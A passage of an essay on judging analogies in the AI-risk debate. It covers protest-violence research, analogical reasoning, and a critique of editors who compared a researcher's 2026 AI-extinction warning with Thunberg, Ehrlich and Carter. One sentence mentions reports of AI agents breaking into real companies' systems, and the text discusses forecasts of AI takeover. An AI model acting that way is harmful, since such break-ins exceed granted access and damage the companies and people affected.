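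In 2018, the criminologist Gary LaFree and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between American extremists who had used violence and those who hadn't. Because everyone in the data had extreme views, those views alone couldn't explain the difference. The violent extremists were more likely to have radical friends, a criminal record, a history of mental illness and no steady work. Moreno-Gama's lawyers describe a mentally ill young man with no criminal history and a part-time job at a pizzeria. By that account he fits the pattern only in part, and correlations alone can't establish a cause.

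Surveys of support for violence are also a poor guide to who will commit it. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that earlier surveys had exaggerated Americans' support for political violence, partly because the questions were vague and some respondents weren't paying attention. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko estimate that about 99 per cent of people with radical opinions never act on them.

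Apocalyptic talk could still raise the risk of violence. If it raised a listener's chance of attacking someone from one in ten million to one in a million, almost every listener would remain peaceful, but there would be ten times as many attacks. No study has measured such an effect for AI, but anyone who addresses millions of people should take the possibility seriously. They can do so without hiding the danger, by stating how uncertain their forecast is and telling frightened listeners what they can lawfully do about it.

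### What violence says about a cause

Violence by a few adherents is almost no evidence about whether a cause is right, since people have killed for worthless causes as well as good ones. To argue otherwise is guilt by association. Slavery was wrong even though John Brown and his men dragged five settlers from their homes in Kansas in 1856 and killed them, and women deserved the vote even though suffragettes planted bombs in Britain shortly before the First World War.

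Any cause that attracts enough people will attract some who are violent or very ill, whether or not it is right. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the likelihood ratio for such violence is close to one. Violence could be evidence against a forecast if it showed that the forecasters could not reason, but the alleged act of a man who once posted on a forum is not evidence about how Hinton reached his conclusions.

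### How militancy affects support

Violence can still damage a cause, because people judge a movement by those they associate with it. Nadia Bashir and colleagues tested this in five studies, published in 2013 as *The Ironic Impact of Activists*. In one, 228 Americans recruited online described typical feminists and environmentalists, mostly in unflattering terms such as "man-hating" and "tree-hugger". Across the studies, people saw activists as eccentric and militant.

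In the last study, 140 Americans read the same article urging them to live more sustainably. Some learned that its author held rallies outside chemical laboratories, others that the author raised money for local environmental groups, and the rest learned nothing about the author's activism. Although the rallies involved no violence, people who read about them were less willing to adopt the greener habits than people in the other two groups. The sample was small, and people only reported what they intended to do.

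*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people learned about protests that were either moderate or extreme, meaning harmful, highly disruptive or both. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalizing property. Extreme tactics lowered support for the movement in all six experiments, and for its central cause in five. The effect didn't depend much on people's politics or on whether they already agreed with the cause. People tended to see the extreme protests as immoral and therefore to identify less with the protesters.

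By this definition, Stop AI's blockades could count as extreme even if nobody is hurt. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff call their result a dilemma because the tactics that put people off can also win publicity and pressure institutions.

Extreme tactics may also help other groups in the same movement. Willer and Feinberg tested this with Brent Simpson in 2022, in two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more if they also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics. The moderates seemed more reasonable by contrast, although the description of them hadn't changed. Radical aims didn't produce this effect. The results are compatible with the 2020 findings, because the earlier experiments measured support for the group using extreme tactics, while the later ones measured support for moderate groups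 in the same movement.

Evidence from real protests is harder to interpret. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The rise was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But a United Nations climate conference was under way at the same time, and with no comparable population that had not experienced the blockade, the study could not rule out that the conference caused the rise.

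The American civil rights movement offers evidence that radicals can both help and hurt a movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate black organizations had grown as other activists became more militant. The political scientist Omar Wasow found in 2020 that violent protests had pushed nearby white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, told Transformer that a radical wing can draw attention to an issue and help everyone, but can also leave the whole movement "tarnished", particularly if people are violent.

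Leicht's condition, that the public can tell radicals from moderates, is easy to meet when the radicals have their own name and banners, as Just Stop Oil did. It is harder to meet when journalists describe a man accused of attempted murder as a former user of PauseAI's forum. These studies also provide little evidence about the effects of attempted murder. The protesters in Ostarek's study blocked a road, and participants in the experiments mostly read short descriptions of groups they had no reason to fear. An advocate who hoped that an attack on an executive would make PauseAI look moderate would be risking other people's lives on a guess.

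## How can a reader test whether a comparison is fair?

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. For example, both gave light, moved fast, ran through metal and killed animals. Metal points attracted the laboratory kind, so Franklin thought they would probably attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment to find out. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed ways in which the other planets resemble the Earth, such as orbiting the sun and turning on an axis, and concluded that those planets might well have inhabitants.

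Both men reasoned from a list of similarities, but Franklin's argument was much stronger. In his laboratory, the twelve properties and the attraction to points had repeatedly occurred together. Reid knew of only one inhabited planet and couldn't tell which of its features made life possible. The philosopher Paul Bartha discusses both cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), where he looks for what makes such an argument good.

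### Why counting similarities doesn't work

Bartha's own account has two conditions. The first, which he calls prior association, requires a clear connection in the source case between the features that the two cases share and the further feature that the speaker wants to carry over. The second, which he calls potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no known difference that would break it. In the boots example, the glue was the connection, and a stitched sole would have broken it.

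One of his examples comes from geometry. A square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, so you might guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area. The guess is good because of the reason the square has the largest area, not because squares and cubes look alike. A rectangle with a perimeter of 40 has sides of 10 + *d* and 10 − *d*, so its area is 100 − *d*², which is largest when *d* is zero. More generally, two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal.

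Now take a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*. Its faces have areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. Fixing the surface area fixes the sum of those three numbers, and their product is the volume squared:

(*ab*)(*bc*)(*ca*) = (*abc*)²

Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal, so the cube has the largest volume for the same reason that the square has the largest area. Even before working this out, you had good reason to take the guess seriously, because nothing in the proof for the square obviously fails in three dimensions.

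An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. Likewise, a critic who compares Coxon with Ehrlich could add that both men had professional expertise, but that similarity is hardly a reason to trust Coxon less.

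Nobody has found a formula for scoring analogies, and the philosopher John Norton thinks nobody will, because each good analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain tops. This inference was sound because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth, not because of any general rule about similar things. If Norton is right, readers can use a checklist to decide which facts to look for, but not to calculate whether a comparison is fair.

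In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran points out that arguments from analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones. People therefore tend to use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for anything better. Superhuman AI is such a subject, so it's unsurprising that both sides rely on comparisons.

### Answering one argument with another

At the Mad Hatter's tea party, Alice claims that meaning what she says is the same as saying what she means. The Hatter answers that she might as well claim that seeing what she eats is the same as eating what she sees. His argument has the same form as hers and obviously fails, so hers fails too unless she has some further reason for her claim. The philosopher Trudy Govier calls this method refutation by logical analogy, and André Juthe calls it refutation by parallel argument.

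A parallel argument is a fair test only if it copies the step that the original argument depends on and has true premises and a plainly false conclusion. Even then, it shows only that the speaker's reasons aren't good enough, and the speaker's conclusion may still be true.

An argument that something is probable, not certain, is harder to refute with a single counterexample. If a reliable forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of dry weather, leaving your umbrella at home is reasonable even if it then rains. Someone who answers a list of false alarms with one warning that came true has shown that the list doesn't guarantee safety. To show that the list isn't a useful guide, he would need to compare many warnings, both true and false.

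### Six questions

These ideas, together with the problem of hand-picked examples, suggest six questions for anyone who meets a comparison between AI-risk advocacy and something else:

1. What conclusion does the speaker want you to draw?
2. Is the description of the earlier case accurate?
3. Does the shared feature bear on that conclusion?
4. Did someone choose the cases before knowing how they ended, or at least without regard to it?
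5. Would the speaker accept the same reasoning against their own side?
6. Does the comparison lead to an examination of the claim about AI, or take its place?

A reader can start by identifying the conclusion a comparison is meant to support, because its fairness depends on that conclusion. Comparing rationalists to a cult may be fair as a remark about particular group houses but worthless as a forecast. An undergraduate's essay, *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, is unusually explicit about its conclusion. It likens predictions of AI catastrophe to Christian ones, argues that climate warnings are different, and concludes that effective altruists should rank climate change above AI alignment. This lets a reader see where to disagree, for instance because the ranking also depends on how bad each disaster would be and how much good extra effort could do.

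Most speakers only hint at their conclusion, so the listener has to supply one and can easily choose something sillier than the speaker meant. Starting with the most modest conclusion still worth stating is safer.

A speaker can misdescribe what people said or how things turned out. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column about overblown fears of technology, includes Alan Turing's remark that we should expect machines to take control. Turing was talking about intelligent machines, and he set no date that has passed. Whether he was wrong is the question in dispute, so listing his remark among the false alarms assumes the answer. The column's example of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have eaten all life, has a similar flaw. Britain's Royal Society judged the idea too remote to need regulation, but that doesn't show it could never happen.

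Checking takes time, and a mistake matters only if correcting it would change the inference. A speaker who gets the date of a famine wrong by a year, for example, may still have a good argument.

Most comparisons go wrong over the feature the two cases are supposed to share. To judge that feature, a reader must know why the earlier case turned out as it did and whether the same reason applies to AI, as Bartha's two conditions require. Sometimes nobody knows, or the experts disagree. LeCun, for example, compares AI to jet engines, while Yampolskiy compares it to perpetual motion. Asking which difference is critical won't settle the question, but it will shift the discussion from jet engines to AI.

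Almost no newspaper comparison passes the fourth question, because people remember warnings by how they turned out. Mazur's 31 controversies pass because another researcher picked them before anyone knew the outcomes. A hand-picked case can still show how a disaster might happen, but not how often such disasters happen.

A reader can answer the fifth question by building a parallel argument that hurts the speaker's side. If someone cites Ehrlich against Coxon, the reader can ask whether asbestos would count in Coxon's favour. If the speaker says no and can't give a reason, he is being inconsistent, though he may still be right about AI. If he gives a reason, it will usually be a difference between the cases that he should have mentioned from the start.

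The last question separates an analogy like Franklin's from a dismissive one. Franklin ended his list of similarities by calling for an experiment. A critic who notices that AI warnings resemble past false alarms could likewise find out why the earlier forecasters were wrong and look for the same mistake in the current warnings. If the critic instead uses the resemblance as an excuse not to look, the analogy works much like Bulverism, because it dismisses the warning without showing that it is false.

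### What busy people can do

A reasonable objection is that nobody has time to examine every prophecy in detail. When a stranger emails to offer a share of a lost fortune, sensible people delete the message without checking whether the fortune exists. Cegłowski's advice about the UFO compound is similar.

Quick rules can help a reader decide what to read, but they are a poor way to decide what is true unless someone has tested them on similar cases. Deleting an unsolicited email that offers money is wise because millions of people have received such offers, and those who replied lost money. The rule "ignore anyone who predicts human extinction" has also been right every time so far, but it would have the same record on a planet where extinction was likely, until extinction happened.

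How carefully people should check a comparison also depends on what they will do with their answer. Someone who privately dismisses Coxon's post does little harm. Editorial boards that tell readers not to worry and senators about to vote on a bill have more influence and usually have staff, so they should at least look up the quotations. Someone with time for only one of the six questions should probably ask the third, which is why the earlier warning failed.

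### Coxon, Thunberg and Ehrlich

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. Two days later his post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). The editorial board of Issues & Insights, an American opinion site, replied on 11 September. The editors began with quotations from Coxon, Thunberg and Ehrlich, and soon added one from President Jimmy Carter. They wrote that Coxon's warning would concern them if they hadn't heard "countless predictions" from experts that human recklessness threatened our existence.

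| Speaker | As the editors print it | What the speaker said |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 2026 | "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" | AI's builders "earnestly believe" that it "could" do so by then |
| Thunberg, 2018 | Climate change "will wipe out humanity" unless people give up fossil fuels within five years | "A top climate scientist is warning" that it will |
| Ehrlich, 1970 | 100 to 200 million people a year "will be starving to death" over the next ten years | The death rate will rise until at least that many are starving |
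| Carter, 1977 | The world "could use up all the proven reserves of oil" by the end of the next decade | It could, if consumption kept rising by 5 per cent a year |

The editors quote Coxon correctly further down, but their opening turns his report of what his colleagues believe is possible into his own statement about what AI can do. The Washington Times (2026) quotes more of the thread, in which Coxon says that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Other insiders can confirm or deny this claim. Forlini reports that Anthropic's head of alignment, Hubinger, confirmed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. But Hubinger's own estimate of more than 10 per cent was for the next decade, which ends several years after Coxon's date.

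The shortened quotation isn't wildly unfair, because Coxon obviously shares the fear. He also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* reproduces a summary of his Fox News interview, in which he warned that self-improving AI could be able to take over the world by the end of the decade if developers don't slow down. An editor who wanted Coxon's own forecast could have quoted that warning.

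Thunberg was quoting an article about a 2018 lecture on melting Arctic ice by James Anderson, an atmospheric chemist at Harvard. Forbes reported his view that people had five years to stop carbon pollution and begin removing it if they wanted to keep any permanent ice. Grit Post, a website that no longer exists, turned this into a headline about human extinction, and on 21 June Thunberg tweeted a sentence from its article. Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn’t predict the world would end in June 2023* gives the full wording, including the opening attribution to a scientist that the editors left out. In FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023), Anderson calls the claim about extinction a "complete fabrication".

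Even in the editors' version, the five years are a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not for human extinction. The prediction therefore didn't fail in 2023, although it's hard to say what would ever prove it wrong. Thunberg still deserves criticism for spreading a false and terrifying report. Anderson's real forecast was also wrong. He had said that at the current rate of loss, the floating Arctic ice would be gone within five years. The editors would have had a better example if they had quoted him accurately.

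Editors cut the words showing that Coxon and Thunberg were each passing on somebody else's view. Anderson denied holding the view Thunberg attributed to him, but Hubinger agreed that he held the one Coxon attributed to him.

The Ehrlich quotation, which writers usually trace to a 1970 article in Mademoiselle, is the editors' best example. It agrees with his book, and the famines that followed killed a tiny fraction of the number he predicted.

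Carter is a weaker example. In his televised address of April 1977, he projected what would happen if oil consumption kept growing at its old rate. It didn't, and ten years later the world was using about as much oil as before. He was also talking about fuel, not human survival. The editors reply that American reserves have grown by 28 per cent since then, but Carter meant the whole world's reserves, which have more than doubled, so the accurate figure would have helped their case.

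Of the three people named as giving earlier warnings, only Ehrlich, when quoted accurately, plainly predicted mass death and was proved wrong when the date passed. The editors chose his warning because it failed, and they give no reason to think that AI researchers are making the same mistake. They say the earlier predictions are why they aren't concerned, so they are using the comparison instead of examining AI.

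A few false alarms are not enough to dismiss the next warning, as a parallel argument shows. Suppose someone had written in January 2020 that he would worry about the new virus in Wuhan if he hadn't already heard experts warn about swine flu in 1976, bird flu in 2005 and swine flu again in 2009. All three killed far fewer people than some experts had feared, but he would have been badly wrong about Covid. But the parallel doesn't show that AI is like Covid. In The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), a columnist comes close to claiming that it is by remarking that London now feels as it did in February 2020, although by that month doctors in China were already recording deaths from the virus.

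### What the editors could have argued

There is a much better argument close to the one the editors made:

1. For a century, well-qualified people have confidently predicted that something humans were doing would soon cause mass death or end civilization.
2. Several of these predictions were definite enough to check, and turned out badly wrong.
3. Some failed because the forecaster extended a trend and underestimated how people would respond to it.
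4. Fear of AI also depends partly on extending a trend, and Coxon has published no new evidence that outsiders can check.
5. So his alarm by itself shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the danger very much, and people who share it should say what would change their minds.

Joseph Grew and Hans Morgenthau are better examples than Thunberg and Carter for the first two steps. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) quotes both men. Grew, a diplomat, thought a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international politics, wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Both were writing about their own field, and neither war has happened.

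An even closer case involves Yudkowsky, one of the people now forecasting extinction by AI. Shariatmadari (2025) notes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That forecast is a good reason to put less trust in Yudkowsky's sense of timing, though not in Hinton's.

The fourth step comes from Forlini, who complains that Coxon named no project that anyone could stop and released no emails or other documents showing that managers had ignored a danger. She thinks the issue is serious and respects him for giving up his Anthropic shares. Giving them up suggests that he is sincere, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

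Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, made an earlier version of the demand in the last step. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* quotes him asking how many years the world has to go on not ending before a forecaster admits his reason was wrong. The article's author wants Yudkowsky to name a date and predicts he never will. The question is fair, though a date suits some forecasts better than others. Coxon's colleagues can be held to the end of the decade only if they said disaster was likely by then, and "could" doesn't mean "likely". It would be more useful to ask them which test results would reassure them, and to ask the editors which results would worry them.

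The people now raising the alarm about AI build the technology, which weakens the comparison with Thunberg. Doyle, who has little patience with climate alarmism, gives this as his reason for not grouping Coxon with the activists, and TechCentral.ie's columnist also admits that warnings from AI's own architects are new. The comparison with Morgenthau is less affected, because he was an expert too. Insiders can also overestimate a danger, as Paul Berg's fears about his own DNA experiments show, and people who know how to train a model may not know whether humanity could stop one.

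A more serious objection is that the fourth step covers only what Coxon published. Regardless of what he withheld, outsiders can read reports of AI agents breaking into the systems of real companies. This objection defeats the editors' original conclusion that there's no need for concern, but not the revised argument, which is only about how much weight to give his alarm.

### Leaded petrol and Chornobyl

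Advocates also choose historical examples that suit their argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that history is full of catastrophic risks "being minimised and ignored", citing examples such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl.

The examples are accurate. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from a lead compound that companies were adding to petrol and went on selling for decades. In 1983, Soviet engineers starting up a reactor in Lithuania found that lowering its control rods could briefly raise the power instead of cutting it. Chornobyl had reactors of the same type, and their designers still hadn't corrected the fault when one exploded in 1986.

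The comparison is unfair if it is used to conclude that AI is another such catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares picked dangers that turned out to be real, just as the editors picked predictions that turned out to be wrong. Shariatmadari answers with a list of failed warnings, from Malthus on overpopulation to Y2K. Y2K is a doubtful example, since the fault was real and people repaired it, but his point stands. A list of ignored dangers can't prove that AI is dangerous, any more than a list of false alarms can prove that it is safe. Shariatmadari doesn't treat the false alarms as proof either, and says a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

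The two examples better support a more modest conclusion. In both, people who controlled a dangerous technology had evidence of a fault and kept using it, partly because changing course would have been costly or embarrassing. AI companies also have a lot to lose, so a company's assurance that its model is safe shouldn't satisfy anyone who can't see the test results.

As in the Exxon comparison, one difference is that the heads of several AI companies have warned the public themselves. That difference is smaller than it looks if Coxon is right that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, but so far the public evidence for that is mostly his word. Either way, the history supports independent inspection of AI companies, though it doesn't show what inspectors would find.

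### A comparison that passes

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium includes AI in a list of technological apocalypses, but it also makes a more careful comparison. He sets aside whether any particular prediction is plausible and tries to find out why belief in such predictions spreads by looking for times and places where it didn't.

Landau-Taylor finds that the nearest premodern equivalent to popular fear of a technological apocalypse was the Christian movements that expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia, whereas the modern fear is that machines will destroy it. The Industrial Revolution didn't start that fear either. When Franklin saw the first hot-air balloons, he realized that air power would change war, and hoped it might persuade rulers that war was foolish. From the 1860s, trains and electric light changed ordinary city life, but the public still didn't expect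 technology to end civilization. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but few other people paid attention. Landau-Taylor's evidence suggests that rapid technical change isn't enough by itself to make such fears popular.

His conclusion is clear, and he compares how ideas spread, which bears directly on it. He also includes periods of rapid change without popular dread, so he avoids the editors' mistake of collecting only the cases that fit. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines would one day be humanity's masters and that people should destroy them all. A critic might cite this letter, but Butler was one writer and at least half joking, so it is hardly evidence of a popular fear.

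The same reasoning applies to beliefs Landau-Taylor might like better. Hopes that technology will bring peace or abundance presumably also spread for social reasons, and that wouldn't make them false. So the comparison doesn't settle the question about AI.

His joke that demand for apocalypses exceeds the supply is about how belief in AI risk spreads, not whether it is true. Anyone who uses the joke to argue that AI is safe will need evidence about AI, which a history of public fears can't provide.
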